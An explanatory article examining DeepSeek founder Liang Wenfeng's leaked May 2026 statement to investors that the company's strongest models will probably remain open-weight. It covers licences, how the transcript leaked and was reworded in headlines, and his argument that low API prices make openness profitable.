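# DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's statement that its top models will stay open source

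## DeepSeek and what it means to open a model

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that the company's strongest models would probably stay open source, so that anyone could download and run them. The remark became public in July through a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed. 刘 (2026) reported it in Chinese, including the word "probably" (大概率), in *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* for the business outlet Yicai. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a risk policy that lets it open its most capable models only under certain conditions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the policy in English.

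DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, builds large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models and had been Liang's main business. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reports that in May 2023 High-Flyer gave the name DeepSeek to a new, independent organisation for large models, whose stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the intellectual work people do. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of a later interview with Liang, gives High-Flyer's last valuation as $8 billion and describes it as the only backer outside China's big technology companies with a reserve of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. High-Flyer's funding meant that DeepSeek had no outside shareholders until 2026, when it completed its first fundraising round, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek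 prioritises AGI over profit* (2026).

Liang studied artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University, and his interviewers found that he spent his days reading papers and writing code, as his researchers do. He seldom speaks in public. As of January 2025, he had given the media two interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves (暗涌), according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a reprinted Reuters profile. That leaves little to compare the leaked transcript with, though one of the two interviews directly addresses whether DeepSeek would ever close its models.

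### Weights and who holds them

A trained language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts the text well. Running the trained model to answer a request is called inference, and it requires the weights, a program that does the arithmetic, and enough hardware. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the larger of two models the company released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them on any one token (a word or a piece of a word). The files for the smaller model, V4-Flash, total 160 gigabytes, and those for V4-Pro total 865 (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*), so hardly anyone can run V4-Pro at home, although anyone may download it.

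The maker of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. People use the model through an app or, if they are building their own software, through an API, a paid connection that sends requests to the maker's machines and returns the answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. DeepSeek offers V4 both as a download and through an API, which customers can use much as they would use OpenAI's.

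R1, an earlier model, illustrates the difference. When it launched in January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) told API customers to call it by the name "deepseek-reasoner". By April 2026 that name led to V4-Flash, and DeepSeek (2026) said in its V4 announcement that the name would stop working on 24 July, so API customers had to switch. Anyone who downloaded R1 in 2025 can keep running it for as long as their hardware lasts, and can keep sensitive data in-house. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek gives data privacy as one reason for opening weights, along with faster research and letting outsiders inspect how a model behaves.

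### What a release contains and what it leaves out

DeepSeek posted the V4 weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, along with code for running them and a long technical report on how it built V4. The weights and code are under the MIT licence, according to the V4 model card, a short fact sheet from DeepSeek (2026).

The MIT licence is a short text that programmers have attached to ordinary software for decades, and it is among the most permissive licences. According to the summary quoted in ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License* (2026), it allows commercial use, modification, distribution and private use, provided that copies keep the licence and copyright notice. A company may retrain V4 on its own documents and sell the result as a closed product without paying DeepSeek or sharing its improvements or source code. The licence has no list of forbidden uses. Under "acceptable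 use", the V4 card refers API customers to DeepSeek's terms of service but gives only the MIT licence for people who download the model.

The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the method in enough detail that a competent rival could learn a good deal from it. It gives the equations of the new architecture, down to the number of repetitions in one normalising step (20). It also explains how DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to reproduce their abilities.

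DeepSeek is much vaguer about its training data. It trained both V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, which it describes in the model card as public internet data and data licensed from third parties. It says its researchers produced the question-and-answer pairs for the later stages of training, a small portion of them possibly based on what users had typed. It names no datasets or suppliers. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which grades developers on disclosure, had already reviewed the same two-part description, along with DeepSeek's statement that V3's base model learned only from "plain web pages and e-books". In its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the center gave the company a score of 0 on data acquisition.

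DeepSeek has also released code for running V4, but not the full program it used to train the model. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* reproduces the model card for a later V4 update, which points to a folder with tools for converting the weights and some chat demos.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published the closest thing to an official definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under it, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must therefore provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. The data may stay private if the developer cannot lawfully share it. V4 meets the requirements for weights and licence but not for training code.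 It also fails the data requirement, because "publicly available information on the internet" is too vague a description for a skilled person to build an equivalent system from.

Hardly anyone in the news uses the term that strictly. In its press release for R1, DeepSeek wrote of "open-sourcing the model weights", as translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026) reported that the company described V4 as the most powerful open-source platform. In both cases "open source" means open weights. Liang's remark to investors is best read the same way, as a statement about what people will be able to download. It doesn't commit DeepSeek to releasing training data or the full training code. According to 程, the December policy uses the narrower term and commits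 DeepSeek to 开源权重 (open weights).

### Why a release is final

DeepSeek could remove V4 from its Hugging Face page, but anyone who already has the model would keep their copy, and the MIT licence lets them share it. A stricter licence for the next model would not change the terms for existing copies of V4.

The same goes for safety. A company that serves a model from its own machines can filter requests, block an account or withdraw the model when somebody finds a dangerous use for it. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that once the weights are out, DeepSeek has less control over their use, and the filters on its servers are not included with the files. Any caution DeepSeek trained into the weights remains in them at release, but anyone who has the weights can erode it through further training. If a serious danger comes to light six months after release, DeepSeek can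 publish a warning or a better model, but it cannot recall the weights.

Liang's statement therefore has no bearing on V4 or earlier models, which are open whatever he decides. It concerned models that DeepSeek had not yet released. The company can hold one of these back this year and open it next year, but it cannot take back a model it has already opened. A developer with doubts about a particular model therefore has a reason to wait, even if it believes in openness in general, and the word "probably" in Liang's statement leaves room for that.

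### The releases up to V4

DeepSeek's record of openness before the investor meeting is consistent, apart from a complication in the licences. It released V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion weights, on 26 December 2024. DeepSeek (2024) announced it as the company's "biggest leap forward yet" and "fully open-source", without naming a licence. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek V3 emerges as China's most powerful open source language model*, the weights came under DeepSeek's own licence, which was free and irrevocable and allowed commercial use but prohibited military applications. That prohibition alone would disqualify V3 under the Open Source Initiative's older definition for software, which does not allow a licence to exclude any field of use.

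R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek built it on V3's base model, trained it to reason at length before answering, and said it matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. This time DeepSeek released the code and weights under the MIT licence, and its announcement highlighted the change under the heading "License Update!" DeepSeek also allowed others to train models on R1's answers, which is known as distillation, and released six smaller models it had made this way. R1 and V3 made the company famous outside China.

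V4 followed V3.2, released in December 2025, and came out on 24 April 2026 as a preview in the two sizes, Pro and Flash, again under the MIT license. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the base version of V4-Pro beats all of DeepSeek's earlier base models in reasoning, coding, long documents and general knowledge.

Each of the three was DeepSeek's strongest model when it was released, R1 at least for mathematics, code and other reasoning problems. Each time, DeepSeek released the weights together with the paid service, so paying customers got no head start. The company had already opened its best model several times when Liang spoke to the investors, which is decent evidence that he meant what he told them.

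DeepSeek's release record is weaker evidence about what it would do with a model that leads the world. V4-Pro still fell slightly short of the best closed models on reasoning tests, and DeepSeek estimated that it trailed them by about three to six months. Opening a model that trails the best gives away less than opening the leading one, and adds less to what a malicious user could already get elsewhere. Outsiders also can't tell from a list of releases whether a lab is withholding a stronger model.

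### What Liang said in 2024

Liang had taken the same position long before he spoke to the investors. In July 2024, some weeks after DeepSeek's earlier V2 model set off a price war among Chinese AI companies, Waves published its second interview with him. The interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both started open and later closed, and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. Liang answered, in ChinaTalk's translation, "We will not change to closed source," and added that having a strong technical ecosystem first was more important.

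Liang had given his reasons a little earlier, when the interviewer asked what would protect DeepSeek if it published its inventions. With a technology this disruptive, he said, secrecy gives only a temporary lead, and OpenAI's closed approach had not kept others from catching up. He saw the company's protection in its team, whose know-how and culture of producing new ideas competitors could not download. He claimed that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing. Engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, he said, and a company that shares earns respect and attracts people. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one".

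Liang's claim that publishing costs nothing was easy to make while a hedge fund financed DeepSeek and, as he told Waves in the same interview, the company had no plans to raise money in the short term. Two years later he was speaking to people who were about to invest and could fairly ask what they would get for their money. His use of the word "first" in the Waves interview may also matter. If openness serves to build an ecosystem, it might be less useful once the ecosystem exists, although one word of a translated interview is weak evidence for that reading.

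Liang's wording softened from "will not" in 2024 to "probably" in 2026, but the two statements differ slightly in scope. In 2024 he ruled out DeepSeek turning closed as a company. In 2026 he was talking specifically about its strongest models, and a company can withhold one of those while still publishing the weights of everything else.

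## What Liang told investors in May 2026 and how the July headlines changed it

The softer wording of 2026 comes from a closed meeting DeepSeek held for investors while it was raising outside money for the first time. 孔 (2026) reports in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* that the fundraising ran from April to the end of June. The file that later circulated is dated 20 May. 李 and 温 (2026), writing for the newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), report in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that the meeting lasted 3 hours and 44 minutes. Liang talked for about two and a half hours and then took questions for about an hour.

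The meeting took place online, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, an English translation of selected questions and answers. In the Chinese text, Liang responds to a comment someone had just typed on the screen that DeepSeek's API was too profitable, which fits an online meeting.

*Low profile, high AI ambition* (Feng, 2026) describes the audience as potential investors. An investor who had taken part in the negotiations told 刘 that DeepSeek invited only a few institutions and put many restrictions on them. That investor's firm stayed out because DeepSeek disclosed too little about how it would make money and how investors could eventually get their money back. At the meeting, training on Chinese-made chips drew the most questions, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an essay on the leaked text. The Low Down translated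 thirteen questions from investors, none about whether DeepSeek's best models will stay open. Liang's remark about those models takes up a sentence or two in a text of about 34,000 characters.

### How the text got out

People in the industry knew about the meeting well before they could read what Liang had said. A Chinese account called "elsewhere" covered the fundraising in June, and its readers talked most about the "legendary" four-hour session. Quotations then circulated from person to person for a month. Late in the evening of 22 July, the account published 52 of them in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026). It had gathered them from several sources and warned that some wording might differ slightly from the original. One group of the quotations is about open source, but the sentence on DeepSeek's strongest model is not among them.

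A PDF of the whole talk spread the same night. By mid-morning on 23 July, the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) had posted the text at length in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), whose title gives a WeChat group as the source. The Phoenix portal's technology desk (凤凰网科技) condensed the file into numbered quotations in *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). Tencent's technology desk (腾讯科技) sorted 118 remarks by subject, from a copy it had obtained, in *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*. 刘's article for Yicai followed in the early afternoon, and Reuters based its story on it.

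### How far to trust it

The best evidence that the transcript is genuine comes from 李 and 温. An institutional investor in DeepSeek, which they do not name, told them that the meeting took place in May and that the content was authentic. The investor's staff are unlikely to have checked all 34,000 characters against a recording, so the confirmation probably covers the substance of the talk and not every word. DeepSeek did not reply when 刘 asked about the text, and three days later Feng wrote that the company had not officially confirmed it.

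The content also suggests that the leak is genuine, because it flatters Liang too much for a smear and is too indiscreet for an advertisement. ChinaTalk quotes him telling investors that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", which no publicist would have written for him. The same essay relays a report that the leak made Liang furious, and that he paused a new funding round and pushed back plans for a stock-market listing. If he did, the pause was short. By late October, 孔 cited reports that a new round was oversubscribed and that DeepSeek had been preparing a listing since late August.

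The 52 quotations from 22 July closely match the longer text, including Liang's comparison of today's business opportunities to sesame seeds and later ones to watermelons. It is unclear whether they are independent evidence of what he said, because the PDF was already circulating that night and outsiders can't tell how much of the collection came from it.

The transcript is less reliable for individual words. 虎嗅网 warned readers that speech-recognition software had produced the text and an AI had then tidied it, that it doesn't identify the speakers, and that names, numbers and phrasing may be wrong. The site had no recording to check against. In one passage, Liang talks about the price of "V3.2 Flash", a model that does not exist; V3.2 and V4-Flash are separate DeepSeek models. In The Low Down's translation, an investor asks about coding agents reaching the "MILES/office level", and the translators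 explain "MILES" as DeepSeek's own training software. The investor more likely meant Mythos and Opus, two of Anthropic's models.

The texts published by 虎嗅网 and 腾讯科技 contain an error in Liang's explanation of why DeepSeek gives things away. Both have him saying that *not* opening its models (不开源) can be seen as a concession to others, which makes no sense in context. The version from the outlet elsewhere doesn't have the stray 不 ("not"), so open source is the concession, which is plainly what he meant. The outlets also differ over how Liang described the openness of Zhipu, a Chinese competitor. 虎嗅网 has him calling it forced (被迫), while in 凤凰网科技's version Zhipu feels chased (被追).

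The transcript is good evidence of what Liang argued but rather poor evidence of his exact wording, which limits how much can be concluded from the difference between "may" and "probably". That uncertainty does not justify the headlines that left out both.

### From "may" to "will"

The remark also reached Turkey. The technology site DonanımHaber reported it in *DeepSeek en iyi modellerini açık kaynak tutmaya devam edecek*. The newspaper Yeni Akit published its version shortly after midnight on 24 July as *ABD'yi bitirmeye kararlılar! Yapay zekada Çin rüzgarı* (2026), a headline that describes China as determined to finish off the United States. The table compares their wording with the earlier versions.

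| Where | Wording | In English |
|---|---|---|
| 凤凰网科技, quotation 13 | 最强的模型可能也是会开源的 | the strongest model may also be open source |
| 凤凰网科技, heading above the quotations | 最强的模型也会开源 | the strongest model will also be open source |
| 虎嗅网, summary | 未来最强模型也会开源 | in future the strongest model will also be open source |
| 刘, article | 大概率也还是会开源 | will most likely still be open source |
| Reuters, article | likely to keep its most advanced models open-source | |
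| DonanımHaber, headline | açık kaynak tutmaya devam edecek | will continue to keep them open source |
| Yeni Akit, summary | yeni modellerin de açık kaynak kodlu olacağını | that the new models will also be open source |

Quotation 13 comes closest to Liang's own wording. It begins more plainly, with 我觉得我们是会开源的, "I think we will open-source." He adds 可能, "may", only when he gets to the strongest model, then explains that he sees no benefit in going closed-source. English "may" is a little weak here, because 会…的 around the verb usually expresses confidence. "Will probably be open too" is a fair translation and is close to what 刘 wrote.

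刘's phrase, 大概率, literally means "high probability" and is somewhat stronger than 可能. It appears in reported speech without quotation marks, so it may be 刘's paraphrase. Liang may also have made the point twice in different words. Reuters translated the phrase faithfully as "likely", but the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune ran the story with the weaker "may" in its subheading.

Liang often hedges, so his single 可能 ("may") about the strongest model does not prove that he secretly plans to close the best models. In elsewhere's description, his tone leaves room for doubt most of the time, and the longer text supports this. He says that AI "may" one day account for a tenth of GDP, and that most of what Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, taught about management "may" be wrong by now. But he could also be blunt. He told the investors that he would certainly achieve AGI as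 long as his team stayed together. He was less definite about the strongest model, and he hedged just after saying without any "may" that DeepSeek would open its models.

Headline writers turned Liang's statement into a firm promise, and Chinese editors did so before Yeni Akit. 凤凰网科技 headed its quotations on open source with the sentence in quotation marks but without the qualifier 可能, as though Liang had said it that way. The word appears in quotation 13. The summary at the top of 虎嗅网's page also omits it, a few lines above the site's warning to treat the wording with caution.

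DonanımHaber's full headline hedges only the effect on the Americans (*Amerikalıları zora sokabilir*, "it could put the Americans in difficulty") and presents the openness of future models as settled. Liang had been unsure about the models and had made no claim about the Americans. Yeni Akit's summary also drops the word "strongest", which turns a remark about DeepSeek's best model into a statement about its new models in general. About thirty hours had passed since elsewhere published its 52 quotations, which did not include the sentence.

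### What Liang said about rivals

Liang was speaking privately to investors, explaining how DeepSeek works and why giving models away would not ruin it. DonanımHaber's summary introduces the news as unwelcome to DeepSeek's Western rivals. Open models may well hurt American companies, but Liang was not addressing them.

His remarks about competition are mild. In 腾讯科技's version, he says DeepSeek does not want to become the opponent of any internet company, large or small, and would rather help them. Elsewhere, he reportedly says he would be glad to see Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, all Chinese AI model makers, do better. When he compares DeepSeek's openness with another company's, he chooses Zhipu.

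Liang estimated that DeepSeek was one to two years behind the United States, with about a twentieth of the computing power. The estimate is loose, since he gave several figures in quick succession, from six months to two years. He wanted to cut the gap to six months or even three, and in 凤凰网科技's version he adds that DeepSeek might overtake the Americans in some respects. But he attributed the gap to resources, above all chips, and the phrase "Determined to finish the US" goes far beyond what he said.

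Like the Turkish editors, Hu Xijin, a nationalist commentator and former editor of the Chinese tabloid Global Times, turned the talk into a contest. On 24 July he praised Liang for leaving the American AI giants far behind. In *胡锡进：梁文锋倾吐衷肠，甩出美国AI巨头好几条街！*, 胡 (2026) contrasts DeepSeek's openness with OpenAI and Anthropic, which he accuses of wanting to keep all the gains from AI for themselves. He also sees open source as a counterweight to American dominance. Near the end, though, he admits that Liang and the founder of Moonshot had probably never thought about any of this and were simply following their moral instincts, so the geopolitical reading is Hu's own.

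### What the remark left undefined

Even with the "may" restored, the sentence is ambiguous, because "our strongest model" could mean the strongest one DeepSeek sells or the strongest one it has trained. The difference was hardly noticeable as long as DeepSeek offered its top models for sale and for download at the same time. It would matter a great deal if DeepSeek kept a better model for its own researchers.

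Liang gave no timetable either. DeepSeek could open a model a year after launch without contradicting him. By then the model might no longer be the strongest, and customers who needed the best would have had to pay for the API in the meantime. He also didn't mention a licence, so terms as restrictive as V3's would fit his statement as well as the MIT licence would.

It is just as unclear how long the intention would last. 李 and 温 quote Liang as saying elsewhere in the talk that discussing product lines or a path to profit at any point in the past three years would have been a waste of time, because nobody could foresee what was coming. Given that view of planning, he probably did not mean his remark on openness to bind the company for a decade. His stated reason was that he saw no benefit in closing in May 2026, and that could change.

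Liang did not say what might change his mind. The transcript gives little reason to read his "may" as an exception for dangerous models, even though DeepSeek adopted a risk policy in December. According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours.

### Whether DeepSeek opens the same model it uses

Another remark from the meeting would fill some of these gaps if it were as strong as some reports suggested. The financial news service Sina Finance (新浪财经) reported in *梁文锋：不追求成为下一个字节或腾讯 克制与开源的战略选择* (2026) that DeepSeek's open models are the same as the models it uses internally (内部使用模型). If that were right, DeepSeek would have no better models in reserve, and the public could download the same models its researchers use.

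The quotations are more limited than that. In elsewhere's collection, Liang says that the open model is the same as the one "we deploy ourselves" (我们自己部署), and that DeepSeek will not open a weaker model while deploying a better one. 凤凰网科技 has nearly the same words but runs the question "is it the same?" into the answer. The text does not separate speakers, so an investor may have asked the question. In October, 字母榜's *梁文锋把赚钱的秘密开源了* (2026), an article about software that DeepSeek had just given away, repeated the remark with the word "deploy" still in it.

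Deploying a model means putting it on servers where it answers requests. In 凤凰网科技's version, Liang next discusses DeepSeek's consumer service, which he says he had basically open-sourced over the previous year without seeing any conflict. This most naturally means that people who download a DeepSeek model get the same model its customers use. He was not talking about unreleased models, which DeepSeek must have, if only because it trains and tests each model before launch.

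This matters more for DeepSeek than it might for another company. In the question session that The Low Down translated, Liang tells investors that a new model's first purpose is to be useful to DeepSeek itself, because a model that speeds up the company's research brings the next version sooner. He calls this the fastest route to AGI. DeepSeek's researchers could therefore use a new model for months before anyone outside the company could, and what Liang said about deployment would still be true.

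For models that DeepSeek does sell, the deployment remark is firmer than the sentence that made the headlines, because it has no "may" in it. Taken strictly, it rules out even a delay in releasing the weights, since DeepSeek would meanwhile be serving a better model than the one it had opened. Liang was speaking off the cuff and may only have been describing current practice. But according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), under the December policy a model needs one approval to run on DeepSeek's own servers and a separate one to be released for download. DeepSeek could now sell access to its best model while only weaker ones are available to download, which Liang had told the investors it would not do.

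## Why Liang thinks open models can still make money

Liang made his remark about the strongest models during a long explanation of how DeepSeek can give its models away and still earn money from them. He told the investors he was explaining this at length because many of the earlier questions had been about open source. He repeated the argument several times, so its outline is more reliable than the transcript's exact wording.

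### Restraint as a strategy

Liang's argument starts with DeepSeek's staff. In the transcript, he describes a company with no performance targets and hardly any formal organisation, where a shared vision keeps people working together. Openness is part of that vision, and he doubts he could organise anyone without it. He says DeepSeek once launched a model at a high price because it feared more demand than it could serve, and the team was unhappy. When he cut the price to a quarter, people cheered in the company chat. He says giving models away has the same effect, because employees feel they have achieved something, and that holds them together.

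This matters to Liang because he says keeping the team is the one interest he cannot compromise on. He considers money and other resources easy to get. His account is believable for a research lab, but he weakened it by indicating that money also helps keep the team together. He told the investors that the new funding round had removed much of the risk of people leaving, because employees had received generous share options.

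Liang also said that a traditional software company might serve a market worth a few billion dollars a year, and that if it opened its product, perhaps only tens or hundreds of millions would remain. But he thought AI may end up as a tenth of GDP. No company could keep that much for itself, he argued, whether its models were open or closed, because others would find ways to stop it. He concluded that a company that wants to succeed needs some way of limiting its own gains.

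Liang calls this 克制 (restraint), by which he means deliberately taking less profit and passing up side businesses to raise the chance of reaching AGI. It includes openness, low prices, and the decision not to fight ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for chatbot users in 2025. Later in the talk, he said that a company that wants 5 percent of the world's GDP will lose to one content with 1 percent, which will lose to one content with 0.1 percent. OpenAI's calculations may work on paper, he said, but somebody willing to take less will beat it. This holds until a company takes too little to survive.

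The auction is a better argument for low prices than for open weights. A company that keeps its weights secret can still charge very little and be just as hard to undercut. To justify open weights as well, Liang needs his point about staff, and DeepSeek must also have little to gain by closing its models.

Liang said ByteDance keeps its models closed and he could not see what it gained. Even if DeepSeek told everyone everything, he argued, others would find it hard to run the models well and harder still to run them cheaply, because they would need to organise people to apply the known methods. He said small start-ups have too few engineers and large companies have too many managerial obstacles, and he called DeepSeek's size the "sweet point", using the English phrase. He guessed that running costs at Alibaba or Tencent were several times DeepSeek's, according to 虎嗅网. DeepSeek has since given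 away DeepInfer, its inference software, which may make that advantage easier to copy.

Liang said he was not at all worried about others running DeepSeek's models in competition with it. He worried instead that they would get some detail wrong and make the model look worse than it is.

### Six times the price of a server

DeepSeek sets its API prices so that a batch of newly bought servers earns back its cost in about ten months. Liang equated this with "six times profit" (六倍利润) but did not explain the calculation. The figures can be reconstructed from his answer elsewhere in the talk to an investor who asked how quickly AI chips become outdated. Liang said Nvidia's cards can be written off over five years and Huawei's over three at most.

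A server that brings in its own price every 10 months will bring in 6 times its price over five years (60 ÷ 10), when it is written off. At the same rate, a Huawei server that lasts 36 months will bring in 3.6 times its price. These figures are income, so the price of the server must be subtracted to get the profit.

Liang argued that other companies cannot take DeepSeek's customers because running its models costs them more. Suppose DeepSeek spends 1 to process a certain amount of text and charges 6. If another company downloads the same model and runs it on its own servers at a cost of 20, the figure Liang used, it cannot match DeepSeek's price without losing money. But if DeepSeek charged 100, that company could undercut it and still make a large profit. Openness therefore does not hurt DeepSeek if it charges six times its costs, though Liang conceded that it would if DeepSeek wanted to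 charge a hundred times.

The table shows this calculation for a host (a company that runs other people's models for paying customers) that matches DeepSeek's price. The row for 12 and the column for a cheaper host are additions to Liang's example.

| DeepSeek's price | DeepSeek earns (cost 1) | Host with cost 4 earns | Host with cost 20 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 2 | −14 |
| 12 | 11 | 8 | −8 |
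| 100 | 99 | 96 | 80 |

Liang's argument depends heavily on a host's cost being 20, a number he seems to have picked as an illustration. He said Alibaba's and Tencent's costs are "several times" DeepSeek's, which could mean 4, and a host with a cost of 4 makes money even at DeepSeek's price. His claim that hosts have nothing to gain holds only if their costs are more than six times DeepSeek's.

The sum also counts only the purchase of the servers, not the electricity, buildings and staff needed to run them. If the price assumes that the machines are always busy and they stand idle half the time, payback takes 20 months and the multiple falls from six to three. The sum also assumes five years of steady prices, whereas Liang himself expected the multiple to fall to four or three. The biggest omission is research, DeepSeek's main activity. Liang thought that about a billion dollars of revenue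 a year would cover research and all the company's other costs.

Two other figures suggest that six was about right for the API alone. ChinaTalk recalls that in February 2025 DeepSeek published a profit margin of 545 percent on R1's API, which makes income about 6.5 times cost. That number was theoretical, because DeepSeek assumed that every customer paid the full list price. Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, puts DeepSeek's gross margin on API access at 82.9 percent for the first seven months of 2026. About 17 of every 100 yuan of API income therefore went on providing the service, which makes income about 5.8 times cost. The margin across all model sales was lower, somewhere above 50 percent.

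### What other hosts charge

Anyone can check part of Liang's claim, because hosts publish their prices. Token Monopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers* compared 15 providers of V4-Pro before DeepSeek raised its prices in August. For a customer sending 150 million tokens a month and receiving 30 million, DeepSeek charged $91. The next cheapest was the Chinese search company Baidu at $160, and the most expensive was Io Net at $833. The median price was $336, about 3.7 times DeepSeek's.

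At that time, no host undercut DeepSeek or came close to its price, as Liang had told the investors to expect. The prices also set a rough limit on the hosts' costs. If DeepSeek's price was six times its cost, Baidu's price was between 10 and 11 times DeepSeek's cost, so unless Baidu was selling at a loss, its cost was well below 20 times DeepSeek's. The host in the middle charged about 22 times DeepSeek's cost, which is compatible with Liang's figure but doesn't confirm it, since a price includes profit.

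Liang's claim that outside hosts would find no profit in the model was less accurate. Fourteen of them were offering it at higher prices than DeepSeek, presumably because some customers would pay. One reason, according to Sacra, is that business customers often want a model like DeepSeek's without sending their data to DeepSeek. Sacra names Hebbia, an American maker of AI tools, among the firms with this preference. Price is not decisive for such customers, and DeepSeek earns nothing from them.

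The gap narrowed in August, when the finished version of V4-Pro replaced the preview. DeepSeek raised its prices overall and began charging different rates for busy and quiet hours, 张 (2026) reports in *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, an article for the business outlet 豹变. Sacra puts the price increase at 2.3 to 4.5 times.

*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compares what eight providers of the new version cost on a standard set of tasks. DeepSeek is still the cheapest at $1.77 per task, but Nebius, at $1.85, and Novita, at $1.86, cost only about 5 percent more. DigitalOcean costs $2.20 but finishes a task in 13 minutes, compared with 19 for DeepSeek.

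Some hosts now undercut DeepSeek for part of the day. DeepInfra, one of the eight, says on its blog that it has the lowest price for output, at $2.60 per million tokens, and that DeepSeek is cheapest during its quiet hours, which implies that DeepSeek isn't cheapest during busy hours. DeepInfra has an interest in the comparison, but it admits that others charge less for cached input, which is text the host has already processed and the customer sends again. AI agents resend a lot of text, which may be why DeepSeek is still cheapest per task.

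DeepInfra does not seem to have caught up with DeepSeek by lowering its price. At its current rates, the monthly workload in Token Monopoly's comparison would cost $273, the same as before August. Multiplying DeepSeek's $91 by 2.3 and by 4.5 gives a range of about $210 to $410, which now includes DeepInfra's old price. The multiples may not apply evenly to every kind of token, but hosts caught up mainly because DeepSeek became more expensive, much as one would expect from Liang's own example.

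### What restraint costs

Liang told the investors that doubling the price would hardly change how much people use the API (economists call this inelastic demand), so income would nearly double. He also said he did not cut prices further because everyone could already afford them and lower prices would bring in few new customers.

If he is right, DeepSeek gives up a lot of profit by keeping its price low. In the table above, it earns 5 on each unit at a price of 6 and would earn 11 at a price of 12. If use barely changed, doubling the price would more than double the profit, because costs would stay the same. A host with a cost of 20 still could not compete at 12. By Liang's own numbers, then, competition from people who had downloaded the weights did not keep the price at 6 in May. DeepSeek chose to leave that money with its customers in return for contented staff and, he believed, a better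 chance of reaching AGI.

The August price increase tested his claim about demand, and Sacra reports that demand held. It estimates that DeepSeek's annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from $450 million in July to $1 billion in September. Revenue therefore grew about 2.2-fold, near the low end of the price increases. Customers apparently used about as much as before, or somewhat less if many of them paid the larger increases.

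The test is imperfect because DeepSeek improved the model on the same day that it raised the price, and demand was already climbing steeply. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, weekly use of DeepSeek's models rose from 10.5 to 17.3 trillion tokens between late July and early August, before the new prices. Even if use held steady after that, the higher price may have prevented further growth. Still, the price increase didn't drive most customers away, as one this large would have done if they had been very sensitive to price.

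The increase's effect on the ten-month rule is less clear. At prices 2.3 to 4.5 times higher, DeepSeek would recover the cost of a server in about two to four months if its costs and usage stayed the same. Servers have become more expensive since May. 张 cites a report by the investment firm a16z that rents for Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips had risen noticeably since the start of the year. Busy-hour prices also help DeepSeek ration machines it cannot easily buy. But the rule would still hold only if the cost of serving a customer had more than doubled in three months. More likely, DeepSeek has given up some of the restraint Liang described.

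Since 1 November, DeepSeek has also charged separately for web searches and page fetches by its models. In October it gathered its app, website, developer platform and agent software into a new product department (Li, 2026, *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制*). Li expects Liang's restraint to face a new test when product work and basic research compete for the same engineers. In May, Liang had called products a by-product of research and said DeepSeek needed only a few people to look after the API and no sales staff.

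Revenue has reached the level that Liang thought would cover the company's costs, but it is unclear whether it does. 张 argues that greater efficiency lowers the cost of each task but not the total bill, because a lab has to pay for the next model while running the current one, and new demand soon uses up the savings.

### The case for keeping the best model closed

A company that could charge the 100 in Liang's example would lose a great deal by publishing its weights. But he assumed that nobody will be able to charge that much for long, because so many companies make models and the differences between them come down to time and cost. The Low Down reports that he ruled out windfall profits for any model maker. His assumption is reasonable for a lab some months behind the leaders. A lab with a model that nobody else could match would be able to charge far more, at least until the others caught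 up, and open weights would shorten that period. Liang's claim that closing models brings no clear benefit therefore partly describes DeepSeek's position in May 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their best models closed, are betting that such a lead is worth having. Sacra describes them as setting the standard for the most demanding business customers, who also pay for familiar contracts, security reviews and confidence about where their data goes. DeepSeek's low prices do not address those concerns. Its open weights address the concern about data, but only if the customer has someone other than DeepSeek run the model.

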